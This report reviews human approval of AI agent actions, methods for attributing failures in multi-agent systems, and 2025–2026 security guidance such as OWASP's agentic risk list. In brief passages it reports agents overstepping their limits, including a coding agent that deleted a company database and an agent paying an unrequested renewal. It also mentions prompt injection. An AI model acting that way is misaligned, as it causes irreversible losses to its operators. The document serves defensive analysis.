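Approving every action takes so long that people stop doing it properly. In the February data from Anthropic, only 0.8% of its business customers' agent actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Combining this with OpenAI's figures, and assuming 33 seconds per decision as in the best version of Hossain and colleagues' prompt, gives a rough idea of the workload:

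| What a person approves | Requests per 10,000 actions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 92 hours |
| Actions outside the sandbox | 720 | 6.6 hours |
| Irreversible actions | 80 | 44 minutes |
| Actions that the automated reviewer passes on | 3 | Under 2 minutes |

The figures come from different companies and kinds of work, and a model estimated which actions were irreversible. They also measure only effort, and asking for approval less often helps only if the remaining requests include the dangerous ones. Irreversibility is a fairly good criterion for when to ask because it depends mostly on the type of action, whereas a payment threshold depends on an amount that the agent may have misread. But reversible actions can matter too, for instance when an agent saves a false figure that later payments depend on.

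Limiting what the agent can reach also reduces the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. It notes that the reduction is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

Users can also approve a plan instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans more seriously than single commands. But in the invoice example, a plan to pay approved invoices would be sound, and the error would appear only when the agents carried it out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers wrongly treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

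Checks in the middle of a task can save time as well as prevent harm. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work if an early error goes unnoticed. In a test with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, checks at the points the model selected cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. In an earlier study with eight people, one participant said that checking every step would be worse than doing the task without the agent. The model minimises time, so it would need another rule for actions such as payments, where a mistake does more harm than the time lost redoing the work.

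How much human review a system needs also depends on how well it identifies its doubtful outputs. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, while the other needed them to review 29.6%.

In the invoice example, a clerk who approves each payment should see the invoice, the amount the agent extracted and the supplier's recent bills on one screen. If the agent extracts €48,000 from an invoice for €4,800, the error is much easier to notice with the invoice in view than when the screen shows the amount next to the word "approved". At 33 seconds each, checking 20 invoices a day would take 11 minutes.

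## Whether a failure has a single cause, 2026

When a checker or a clerk approves a wrong payment, at least two errors have occurred, because one component produced the false figure and another accepted it. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 definition of a decisive error covers only the earlier mistake. Many researchers still assume that a failure has one cause. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), for example, describes runs of dozens or hundreds of steps in which only one early decision introduces the fatal error. During 2026, others argued that many failures have several causes, or that a later step is more plausibly the cause.

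### Experts who expect different routes

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) argued that agents can usually reach a goal by several valid routes, and that people who expect different routes will blame different steps. In its example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks they could just as well start by writing code, so only the first considers an early coding step a mistake.

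To measure this disagreement, In and colleagues built MP-Bench, a set of 289 runs from 121 agent configurations. Magentic-One produced 169 of the runs, averaging 33 steps each, and automatically assembled teams produced the other 120, averaging eight. They hired three experts through a freelance platform after interviews and trial tasks. Each expert independently reviewed every step of every run, marked the faulty steps, explained what was wrong and described what the agent should have done. This took each expert about 115 hours.

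All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Exactly two experts marked 27.8%, and a single expert marked the remaining 56.1%. The disagreement rate between some pairs of experts reached about 60%. Because of this, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them instead of choosing one cause per run. For the misread invoice, all three experts might mark the reader agent's €48,000 figure at step 2, two might mark the checker's approval at step 4, and one might object that the orchestrator used only one reader at step 1. A developer would get all three criticisms in that order.

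These figures probably exaggerate how much experts disagree about causes. The experts had to judge whether each action was correct and mark every repetition of an error, so two of them could mark different minor mistakes and still agree on which mistake made the run fail. When only one expert marked an error, the other two may also have missed it, since the experts spent an average of 31 minutes on each of the longer runs. They never discussed their answers, so it is hard to tell a disagreement from a missed error.

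Judges seem to agree more often when they have to name one step. *ReCast* (2026) had three models from different companies each choose a single root cause for 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, two agreed on another 346, and people had to settle the other 384. Models share errors, so their agreement doesn't prove that they were right. About a quarter of the runs needed a person to decide, so many failures are probably ambiguous even when judges only have to name one step.

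### Whether the benchmark made models look weak

In and colleagues also tested models on MP-Bench. They had each model make three separate lists of every error it could find in a run, at a setting that lets its answers vary. They combined the three lists in the same way as the experts' marks, so a step that appeared in all three ranked highest. They compared this ranking with the experts' using nDCG, a measure that is 1 for a perfect match and gives most weight to the top of the list.

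Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the others, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. A model's answers also varied between attempts, much as the experts' did. In and colleagues conclude that sampling models several times can recover the experts' range of answers. They argue that the near-random scores on Who&When resulted from its assumption of a single correct answer rather than from weak models.

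The scores show that models recognise many of the steps that experts consider wrong. But Who&When requires a model to name the one step that decided the outcome, which is harder because a single answer can't earn the partial credit that a list of six errors can. In and colleagues did not score the same answers both ways, so their results can't separate the effect of dropping the single-cause assumption from the effect of an easier task.

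Repeated sampling also probably does not capture different points of view. If it did, scores should drop when the models' answers hardly vary. At the setting with the least variation, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score fell only from 0.592 to 0.587, and GPT-5.1's stayed at 0.552. Only the small model Qwen3-8B fell much, from 0.455 to 0.389. Combining different models was more useful. The best group of three scored 0.50 on the Magentic-One runs, compared with 0.44 for the best single model.

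There is more direct evidence about the Who&When labels from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*. They reviewed 29 of the labels and considered 14 of them uncertain. In nine of the 14 cases, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, the fault lay between two agents. In one run, for instance, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one of these problems.)

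GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so doubtful labels did lower the scores, but they weren't the only reason. Using the same labels, Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built system's runs from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the guidance the human experts had followed. GPT-5 also missed almost half of the clear cases, although 15 cases are too few for a precise estimate. In and colleagues seem to be right that the benchmark made models look worse than they were, but wrong to attribute nearly all of the low scores to it.

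### The step after which failure is certain

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) keeps the idea of a single failure step but defines it differently, as the earliest step after which every possible continuation of the run ends in failure. A mistake that someone could still catch is therefore not the failure step. If an agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a verifier meant to detect such inventions misses it, the failure step is the verifier's.

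Suppose the orchestrator sends the checker both the invoice and the extracted amount, and the payment agent pays whatever the checker approves. After the misreading at step 2, the run can still succeed, because the checker may notice that the invoice is for €4,800. Once the checker approves the wrong amount at step 4, the wrong payment is certain, because no agent will look at the invoice again. This definition therefore picks out the checker's error at step 4, whereas the earliest correctable error is the reader's at step 2.

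The failure step depends on the rest of the system. If the bank required a person's consent for payments above €10,000, the run would still be recoverable after the checker's approval, and the failure step would be the consent. If the checker had received only the amount, it couldn't have rescued the run. The failure step would then be the orchestrator's step 3 if the orchestrator chose to leave out the invoice, or the reader's step 2 if the software always leaves it out.

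Chen and colleagues apply the formula less strictly than it is written. Models don't always behave the same way, so a payment agent might question a strange amount once in a thousand runs. Taken literally, the formula would then not count failure as certain until the money left the account at step 6. Selecting the checker requires considering only what each component is responsible for, and someone has to have assigned those responsibilities.

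People can apply the definition fairly consistently. Before discussing the uncertain cases, three annotators with complete traces reached a Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of 0.64 on which step was at fault and 0.72 on which component was. These figures aren't comparable with those from MP-Bench, but they suggest that many disagreements go away when annotators have a clear definition and enough information.

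### What a complete trace adds

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems. Two are the systems used in Who&When, and the third is SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, whose planning and tool use count as separate components. Each trace includes every component's inputs, instructions and settings, and comes with the software needed to rerun the system. Who&When records only what the agents produced. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, a developer couldn't reliably locate the failure from that record.

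They tested the value of this information by giving GPT-4o different parts of the trace. The model could look up individual steps and knew the correct answer to the task:

| Information available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, settings and system design | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| Complete trace and partial reruns | 67% | 33% |

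In the invoice example, only the inputs would show whether the checker was at fault or the orchestrator had left out the invoice.

Reruns helped only a little, perhaps because the method was limited. It attempted to correct up to three suspected steps and checked only the three steps after each attempt, since many runs would have failed later for other reasons. Early errors remained especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, GPT-4o located 52% of the failure steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Newer models would probably do better with the same traces.

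### Splitting the cause between two steps

Rerunning a system can also let investigators measure what a component does instead of judging what it should have done. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes going back to a step many times, each time letting the same model decide again and running the system to the end. If the outcome often improves, the decision at that step mattered. But rerunning from an early step also repeats every later decision, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment.

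A checker that has the invoice might reject the €48,000 in most reruns, while the payment agent would pay it in all of them, so the point of commitment is step 4. If the checker doesn't have the invoice and always approves, the point of commitment moves back to the reader at step 2. This is similar to Chen and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't require anyone to specify the checker's duties.

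When two errors cause a failure only in combination, a single step is a poor answer. Correcting either would have prevented the loss, so each looks fully responsible on its own. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each step adds to the chance of failure. Suppose the reader misreads 2% of invoices and the checker misses 20% of the errors:

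| What stays as it happened | Chance of a wrong payment |
|---|---|
| Neither decision | 0.4% |
| The misreading only | 20% |
| The approval only | 2% |
| Both | 100% |

The misreading adds 19.6 percentage points if the checker decides afresh (20 − 0.4) and 98 if the approval stands (100 − 2), for an average of 58.8. The approval adds 1.6 points if the reader decides afresh and 80 if the misreading stands, for an average of 40.8. The reader therefore gets about 59% of the responsibility and the checker 41%.

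The reader's share is larger because its mistake was less likely. This is a reasonable way to measure what was unusual about the run, but using it to assign blame would penalise the more reliable component. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial examples with known answers, where it correctly divided a joint failure almost equally. Like AgenTracer's reruns, the method needs a safe copy of the system.

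### Graphs of which step affected which

The order of the steps in a trace doesn't show which ones influenced which. Several methods from 2026 reconstruct these influences as a graph before looking for the cause. One is CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, introduced in February. It uses a language model for most of the following work:

1. Divide the run into subtasks, and record what each agent observed, thought, did and got back.
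2. Link each step to the earlier outputs that it used.
3. Write down what a correct result for each subtask would look like, because a trace rarely contains the right answers to intermediate steps.
4. Work backwards through the subtasks, and examine the agents and steps in any that fall short.
5. Discard steps that only passed on a faulty input, and errors that a later step corrected.

When given the correct answer, CHIEF found the labelled step in 52.0% of Who&When's generated runs and 29.3% of the runs from the hand-built system. Prompting a model with the graph alone found it in 24.6% and 19.0%, respectively, so the later stages matter as much as the graph.

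Because of the fifth stage, CHIEF would probably treat the checker's approval of the invoice as an error passed on from the reader, since the checker received a false figure. This treatment is reasonable for the payment agent, which had no means of checking the figure, but awkward for the checker, whose job was to stop false figures.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for drawing the graph. It links two steps only if a model judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. After choosing a suspected step from the graph, DCFA has a model write a corrected version of the run. It then estimates how much closer the outcome gets to the right answer as each further step is corrected, and moves to neighbouring steps if correcting them makes more difference. A language model predicts these outcomes without rerunning the agents, so the method's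 accuracy depends on how well the model guesses what the agents would have done.

Averaged over six models, DCFA found the right step in 44.8% of the generated runs and 20.7% of the hand-built system's runs. ECHO, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, found it in 32.3% and 16.7%. Most of the gain came from the graph. The imagined corrections added only about two and three percentage points, and increased the time per run from 32 seconds to 300.

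When a failure has several causes and no single correction would save the run, DCFA selects the step whose correction would help most. In one case, agents had to find a missing character in a program written in the obscure language Unlambda. The web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. DCFA chose step 12. The rule gives a developer somewhere to start, but repairing the chosen step will not be enough by itself.

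The CHIEF paper reports no tests on failures that build up from many small errors. Both methods are scored against Who&When's labels, which name one step per run, so higher scores can't show that a single step caused the failure.

### What to repair first

Some researchers want a single cause because a developer can't repair everything at once and has to decide where to begin. Which cause they choose depends on a convention. *HPFA* (2026) selects the earliest step whose correction could save the run, and treats later repairable steps as its consequences. DeFA, a method by Deng and colleagues, instead compares how directly each candidate explains the failure.

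In the invoice case, the checker's error is also only partly a consequence of the reader's. The checker would have had nothing to miss if the reader had been right, but a checker that doesn't compare amounts will let the next misreading through as well. A developer can still use a ranking like the one in MP-Bench to decide where to start, without dismissing the checker's mistake. The two aims needn't conflict in practice, since DuoTrace, the filter for unusual steps built by Zhang and colleagues, improved both the search for single causes and the rankings on MP-Bench.

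Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, drop the requirement that a single correction save the run. They count every step that contains an error, such as a hallucination or a faulty tool call, if the error contributes to the failure and is not corrected later. This covers cases the older definition cannot handle, such as a misread amount combined with a wrong bank account, because both errors count. The drawback is that whoever labels the run must judge whether an error contributed.

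For the invoice, with a checker that has the document, the definitions give these answers:

| Definition | Answer |
|---|---|
| Earliest correctable error | Reader, step 2 |
| First step after which failure is certain | Checker, step 4 |
| Last step where deciding again helps | Checker, step 4 |
| Shapley value, with the error rates above | Reader 59%, checker 41% |
| All contributing errors | Reader, and the checker if its approval counts as an error |
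| Ranking by experts | Probably the reader, then the checker |

The earliest correctable error is a good place to start a repair, because correcting it gives every later agent the right figure, but a repair should be judged by whether it works. Ma and colleagues' method edits the orchestrator's plan or instructions at a suspected step and reruns the system from there, which turned 18–28% of Magentic-One's failed attempts into successes. They found that several different changes could each rescue the same run, so a developer can choose the one that takes the least work. But rescuing one run doesn't repair the system. Replacing €48,000 with €4,800 would correct this payment but leave the reader just as likely to misread the next invoice.

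Insisting on one cause can also lead to the wrong repair, such as retraining a model to work around a broken tool. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, recommends replaying a failure while changing the model, its instructions and its tools one at a time. If this doesn't isolate the cause, the failure keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown".

Knowing the last point at which the system could have stopped the error is more useful for prevention. The invoice reader may return the correct €4,800 when an engineer runs the invoice again, which leaves little to fix. A check just before the payment would catch misreadings whatever their cause, and also amounts the orchestrator copied wrongly. The full list of contributing errors helps too, since a company can add a safeguard at each one.

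None of the definitions is enough for assigning blame. Qi and colleagues warn that researchers can confuse the point where a failure first becomes visible, the event that triggered it and the party that should bear responsibility. Chen and colleagues' definition comes closest because it considers what each component was supposed to do, but it can select only a step in the trace. If a developer decided months earlier that the checker didn't need to see invoices, the trace won't include that decision. DCFA is meant to assist human analysis, not to serve as an automated judge of accountability. Legal responsibility depends on further facts, including who chose to let the agents make payments.

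## Security guidance after agents began to act, December 2025 to September 2026

Between December 2025 and September 2026, security guidance moved toward limiting the damage from wrong model output. A company can do this, for instance by capping payments, without first establishing which step caused the error. During this period, OWASP published a list of risks for agents, cyber agencies in five countries issued joint advice, and OWASP revised its list for language models using records of real incidents. OWASP's earlier lists had relied much more on people reading a model's output before it took effect.

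### Cascading failures

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. Two of its ten entries together cover what OWASP called overreliance in 2023. Cascading Failures (ASI08) covers agents and other software that act on one another's errors, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) covers people who act on an agent's errors.

OWASP's ASI08 covers how faults spread and grow "rather than their origin", according to a passage quoted by the security company Adversa AI. The spread has to be measurable or affect a whole system. Overpaying one supplier may be too small an effect to count, even though several agents accepted the wrong figure. It would clearly count if a budgeting agent then cut other departments' spending to make up for the payment.

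SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* lists the symptoms as including rapid spread, spread between customers who share a system, and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for the start of an attack. The company's other agents treat the alert as authoritative and shut down services, causing an outage.

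*Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, Henderson and Nagpal's 2025 draft of the entry, describes a planning agent that hallucinates that "Finance approved mass refunds" and has another agent issue thousands of them. The draft gives three reasons such failures differ from those of ordinary software. Agents' decisions feed into other agents with no person checking each step. Plans that an agent saved while it had bad data can keep influencing it after someone corrects the data. And agents can connect to new tools or to each other while they are running, so an engineer investigating a failure may find a connection that was not in any design.

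Their controls include:

- a program, separate from the agents, that checks each plan against fixed rules before another agent carries it out
- a check at each handoff that stops the run if an output fails it, which they call a circuit breaker
- one-time access to tools instead of permanent permissions
- a memory that keeps old versions and the source of each record, so that staff can restore an earlier state
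- a second agent that has to verify critical decisions.

Henderson and Nagpal also recommend planting faults before release to see how far they spread. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a set of such tests, MAS-FIRE, in which linear sequences of agents were extremely vulnerable and iterative arrangements were much more resilient.

All five attack scenarios in the draft involve an attacker, although its definition also covers hallucinations. This emphasis affects how people use the list. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, a July 2026 study of controls for coding agents, excluded ASI08 partly because it "assumes prior compromise" and ASI09 because of the study's methods, so it has no controls for either. Yet nobody had compromised the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database; it acted on its own wrong guess.

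### People who trust an agent too much

It is unclear whether ASI09 requires an attacker. Sotiropoulos's slides define it as attackers exploiting users' excessive trust. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures coded to OWASP's list, has a broader definition that covers any case in which a person "over-relies on deceptive or incorrect agent output" and takes the consequential action. The broader definition is more useful, because a clerk who pays €48,000 on an agent's advice loses the company the same money whether the agent was hacked or wrong.

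ASI09 also makes failures harder to investigate, because the agent influences a person who then performs "the final, audited action" (PointGuard AI, *OWASP ASI09*), and the records can omit the agent's part in the decision. If a clerk presses "pay" because an agent reported that the amount matched the contract, the payment log may contain only the clerk's name. To reconstruct the decision, the company would need a record of what the agent showed the clerk.

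OWASP's nine guidelines for ASI09 include explicit confirmation before risky actions, tamper-proof records, and a way for users to report suspicious behaviour. OWASP also recommends that interfaces show cues such as "low certainty" and summarise risks in plain language that the model did not generate.

Velida, in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, compares these guidelines with an agent he built to answer questions about his own sleep, weight, food and activity. All 12 of its tools can only read data, so it can't damage a record. But least privilege doesn't limit what a person does on the agent's advice, and a user might change their medication because the agent invented a 23% improvement in their sleep.

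Velida's agent records which tools it called for each answer. This precaution takes little effort and is useful because an answer about the data that involved no tool call is probably a hallucination. He admits that the agent has no button for reporting a bad answer and that an administrator could alter its logs. He also sketches a colour code for risk that would mark answers to simple questions green and answers about trends red. His sample code receives the number of failed tool calls but never uses it, so if a lookup failed and the model made up last night's sleep data, the answer could still be marked green.

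Sotiropoulos's slides suggest which risks to focus on for eight kinds of deployment. They include ASI09 for the six kinds that are not multi-agent systems and ASI08 for the two that are. Many companies will need to focus on both risks. If a clerk makes the final decision on the invoice payment, for example, the agents' error cascades through the system before it reaches the clerk, who may trust it.

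Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, where they write that its risks are not theoretical. They name a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI08 or ASI09. For ASI09, they could have used, for example, the cases of lawyers who filed invented citations, though such cases involved chatbots more often than agents.

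### The advice of five governments

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote their joint guidance mainly for government, critical infrastructure and industry. CISA announced it on 1 May 2026. The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process. In the invoice example, no model would have to read the amounts if the supplier sent them as structured data.

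The agencies illustrate the risks with invented scenarios. In the procurement scenario, an intruder gains a trusted agent's power to approve payments. The organisation had reviewed the agent's broad permissions only once, when it introduced the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. In the structural scenario, an orchestration flaw leads agents to accept hallucinated outputs. An agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and exposes sensitive data. It would be hard to tell whether this was an accident or an attack.

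The accountability scenario is almost the invoice example. Several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. Each agent had a limited task, and the logs are fragmented, so the organisation can't easily tell which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies give several reasons why tracing is hard, and some of their recommendations address them:

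| Difficulty | How it could affect the invoice | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents delegate work in ways operators can't see | The reader passes the page to another agent that nobody knew about | Record who granted each delegation, and set an expiry time |
| Different agents keep separate logs | The reader's log has the invoice, and the checker's has only the amount | Keep one audit log of all exchanges between agents |
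| Tools act outside the monitored system | The bank's software has its own record of the payment | Log tool use in a form that people can read |
| Agents mix their own knowledge with their sources | The reader reports what this supplier usually charges | Require agents to show where key information came from |
| The same prompt can lead to different actions | The reader returns €4,800 when an engineer tries again | Keep comprehensive records by default |

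The fourth recommendation may be the most useful against overreliance, because it lets the next agent or a clerk open the source. It works only if somebody checks the reference, since a model can cite an invoice it misread.

To validate outputs, the agencies recommend confirming critical facts against several sources and having redundant agents check one another. They also recommend clear boundaries between roles. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and should run in environments where they cannot write to the logs.

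The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person has to approve. A threshold on the amount the reader extracted seems to comply, but a misreading could still keep a payment from review. A rule based on the supplier's usual bills or the purchase order would be safer.

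For investigations, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method for finding causes in the system as a whole. It suits failures with several causes better than searching for one faulty step. Investigators using CAST could ask, for example, why the developers never gave the checker the invoice.

### Incidents enter OWASP's rankings

OWASP dates the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications to 3 August 2026. Practitioners' judgement decided the ranking in earlier editions. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the incidents, or 86%, had enough detail for classifiers to sort them by type. The practitioners' vote made up about 75% of the ranking and the incidents about 25%.

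With these weights, incident data can move a risk up or down but rarely outweighs the vote. A risk that scored 40 out of 100 in the vote and 90 in the incident data would have a combined score of 52.5, much closer to the practitioners' score.

Misinformation, the entry that absorbed overreliance in 2024, rose from ninth place to seventh. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it was one of the top risks when judged by incidents, so the incident data seems to have raised an entry that practitioners ranked much lower. Practitioners may see misinformation as a quality problem rather than a security problem.

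The entry's definition of misinformation now also includes false or unsupported information that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. This again covers cases such as a script that pays whatever amount a model returns, which the 2024 revision left out because it described overreliance only as something users do. OWASP recommends basing outputs on authoritative, current sources and having the model verify claims before acting. The second measure is weaker, because agents in experiments often expressed doubt about a false tool result and used it anyway.

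Improper Output Handling, which covers software that accepts model output without validating it, fell from fifth place to tenth. According to the security company Invicti, this was the largest drop on the list. The lower ranking is not a reason to stop validating outputs, because an unchecked payment could count under any of several entries.

### What incident databases miss

Prompt injection, in which text given to a model changes its behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, stayed in first place, though it would not have made the top ten by incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the same argument could defend any risk that experts fear and the data doesn't show. Incident data can help a company choose its next improvement, because it reflects what still goes wrong with defences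 in place, but a company deciding whether to remove a defence needs to know what would happen without it.

The databases probably undercount failures caused by overreliance. A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, which somebody can report and usually repair. A clerk who believes a model's misreading of an invoice doesn't obviously fit there, so most misinformation cases presumably come from the database of harms, which can include only harm that somebody noticed and described. If the supplier keeps the extra €43,200 and nobody notices the overpayment in the accounts, no incident is recorded.

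Other cases can inflate the count, such as reported vulnerabilities that never harmed anyone, widely reported failures that appear several times, and research demonstrations listed with real losses. *The Agent Incident Registry* includes a demonstration with "more than 30,000 authentic downloads" that also ended up in company repositories. This appears to be Bar Lanyado's harmless test package, whose download count doesn't show how many people trusted a model.

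Sorting the records also takes judgement. The deletion at PocketOS could count as excessive agency because of the token, or as misinformation because the agent acted on a false belief about what it was deleting. *The Agent Incident Registry* allows several codes per record. It assigns at least one to each of the 451 records within the scope of OWASP's agentic list, and another 36 records fall outside that scope. The registry warns that its codes index documented mechanisms and do not estimate real-world risk.

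OWASP's data improves on votes alone because it showed that practitioners had underrated misinformation. But like the reports of deleted databases, it can't provide a failure rate.

### Limiting what a wrong output can reach

The newer guidance increasingly assumes that models will make mistakes. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 resources, Wilson says that security has to assume "AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and place enforceable controls around what systems can access, decide and do (OWASP, 2026). OWASP advises developers to expect attackers to eventually get past a model's instructions through prompt injection, and to restrict what the model's outputs can reach. Agencies from the five governments tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment before efficiency.

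OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* distinguishes an agent's reach (the data, systems and actions available to it) from its "blast radius", the harm it could still do. In its example, an agent processing an approved invoice comes across a subscription renewal. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask somebody, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals, but an agent may infer that the renewal is part of the task and try to pay for it. OpenAI recommends giving the agent authority for the task only and putting the approval boundary outside the agent.

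Limits on an agent's actions can prevent more losses than a better model. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices for €4,800 each, and the agent that reads them misreads 2% as €48,000. The company overpays by €43,200 on each of 20 invoices, or €864,000 in all. A better model that made half as many mistakes would cut this to €432,000. If the company keeps the old model but requires a clerk to approve payments above €10,000, the clerk reviews all 20 overpayments. Even if the clerk wrongly approves a quarter of them, the company loses €216,000.

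Unlike the better reader, the limit also guarantees a maximum overpayment per invoice. No payment can exceed €10,000 without a clerk's consent, so the company can overpay by at most €5,200 on one of these invoices, however unreliable the reader becomes. A limit on the daily total would restrict the damage from many small errors.

Reversible actions still allow the error but leave time to undo it. The company could hold each payment for two days, much as Railway now delays deletions. The delay helps only if somebody checks the payment in that time. Undoing the action may not undo everything that followed from it. Henderson and Nagpal's point about leftover plans implies that a budgeting agent could keep using the €48,000 figure after the bank has returned the money.

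A check is independent if it can be right when the agent is wrong. A second agent with only the extracted amount can't be, even if it uses a different model, while a short script that compares the amount with the purchase order can. The three measures fail in different circumstances:

| Measure | €4,800 read as €48,000 | €480 read as €4,800 | Agent wrongly tells a clerk that a supplier is approved |
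|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 limit without consent | Stops the payment | No effect | No effect on a smaller payment |
| Two-day delay | Helps if somebody notices | Helps if somebody notices | Helps if somebody notices |
| Comparison with the purchase order | Stops the payment | Stops the payment | Stops it if there is no order for that supplier |

The comparison works best here, but it needs a correct purchase order. A spending limit needs no information about the invoice, so it still works when the other records are missing or wrong.

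### The Agent Control Standard

In September 2026, OWASP announced that its generative AI security project had received the Agent Control Standard (ACS) as a donation. OWASP's existing documents cover risks, identity, governance and testing, but written guidance doesn't itself stop an agent. OWASP expects ACS to extend the documents towards "practical runtime enforcement", meaning controls that operate while an agent is running.

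ACS is at an early stage as an OWASP standard. The announcement includes no test results and names no company that has adopted it. The announcement's main endorsement came from the head of WitnessAI, a security company that became a sponsor of the project at the same time. He called it an important step towards clear guidance on identity, governance, testing and controls. OWASP reported more than 10,000 downloads of its new Top 10 within 48 hours, but downloads of a list don't show that companies will build a standard into their products.

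A common standard could still be useful. A company that buys its reader agent from one supplier and its payment agent from another currently has to work out how to restrict each one. With a shared standard, it might write one rule that no agent may pay more than the purchase order allows. But the company would still have to choose the right rule. A rule that permits payment of any approved invoice would allow the €48,000 payment, because the checker approved the invoice.

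### Where the advice conflicts

Much of the 2026 guidance recommends adding components to systems whose complexity is part of the problem. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that interconnected agents can spread errors, then recommend redundant agents, a secondary agent that checks tasks against policy, and several independent monitoring systems. If every agent checks every other, three agents form three pairs to test and log, and six form 15. The agencies also warn that one compromised agent can exploit the trust and consensus between agents, which redundancy depends on. Experiments with groups of agents gave mixed results, and different models often make the same mistake, so an extra agent is worth adding mainly when it has evidence the others lack.

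Logging involves a similar conflict. The agencies want organisations to record prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning, decisions and actions, but acknowledge that the resulting logs are often repetitive and contain much that is useless for oversight. They recommend storage-efficient methods that keep the critical information, but nobody knows before a failure which information that will be. For example, the checker's input seems redundant until somebody needs to know whether it included the invoice. One solution is to keep everything in cheap storage and give investigators a short index, such as one line per step with the amount, its source and the agent that passed it on. An engineer could then see the change from €4,800 to €48,000 in seconds and open the full record only for step 2.

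Stopping an agent can also do harm. The agencies advise having agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, and Henderson and Nagpal recommend circuit breakers at every handoff. If each invoice passes through five handoffs and a breaker wrongly stops 1% of correct outputs at each one, about 4.9% of correct invoices would be stopped at least once. That is 48 out of 980, more than twice the number of misread invoices in the batch, and staff would soon learn that most alarms are false. In Sotiropoulos's example of the false security alert, the damage was the shutdown itself. Stopping a payment is usually safe because the company can pay a day late, but stopping may not be safe for a hospital's network.

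The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with the rest of the agencies' guidance, which covers procurement, payments and the approval of high-stakes actions. The agencies also note that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. They may expect some organisations to ignore the restriction and want those organisations to have safeguards. A task that looks low-risk at first can also become riskier, for example when an agent that reads invoices is later connected to the bank.

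### How much evidence the measures have

The case for most of these measures rests on engineering judgement. The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate the security of agents reliably. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents Cisco's own framework, credits OWASP's lists with turning scattered research into testable categories but calls them difficult to translate into controls. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that agents are improving faster than the methods for constraining and auditing them, and concedes that the framework it proposes has not been validated in practice.

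Research on agents supports some recommendations better than others:

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent can't use access it doesn't have, and several agents deleted data with access they didn't need |
| Checking a figure against its source | Agents that could not see the source adopted most false claims in one experiment |
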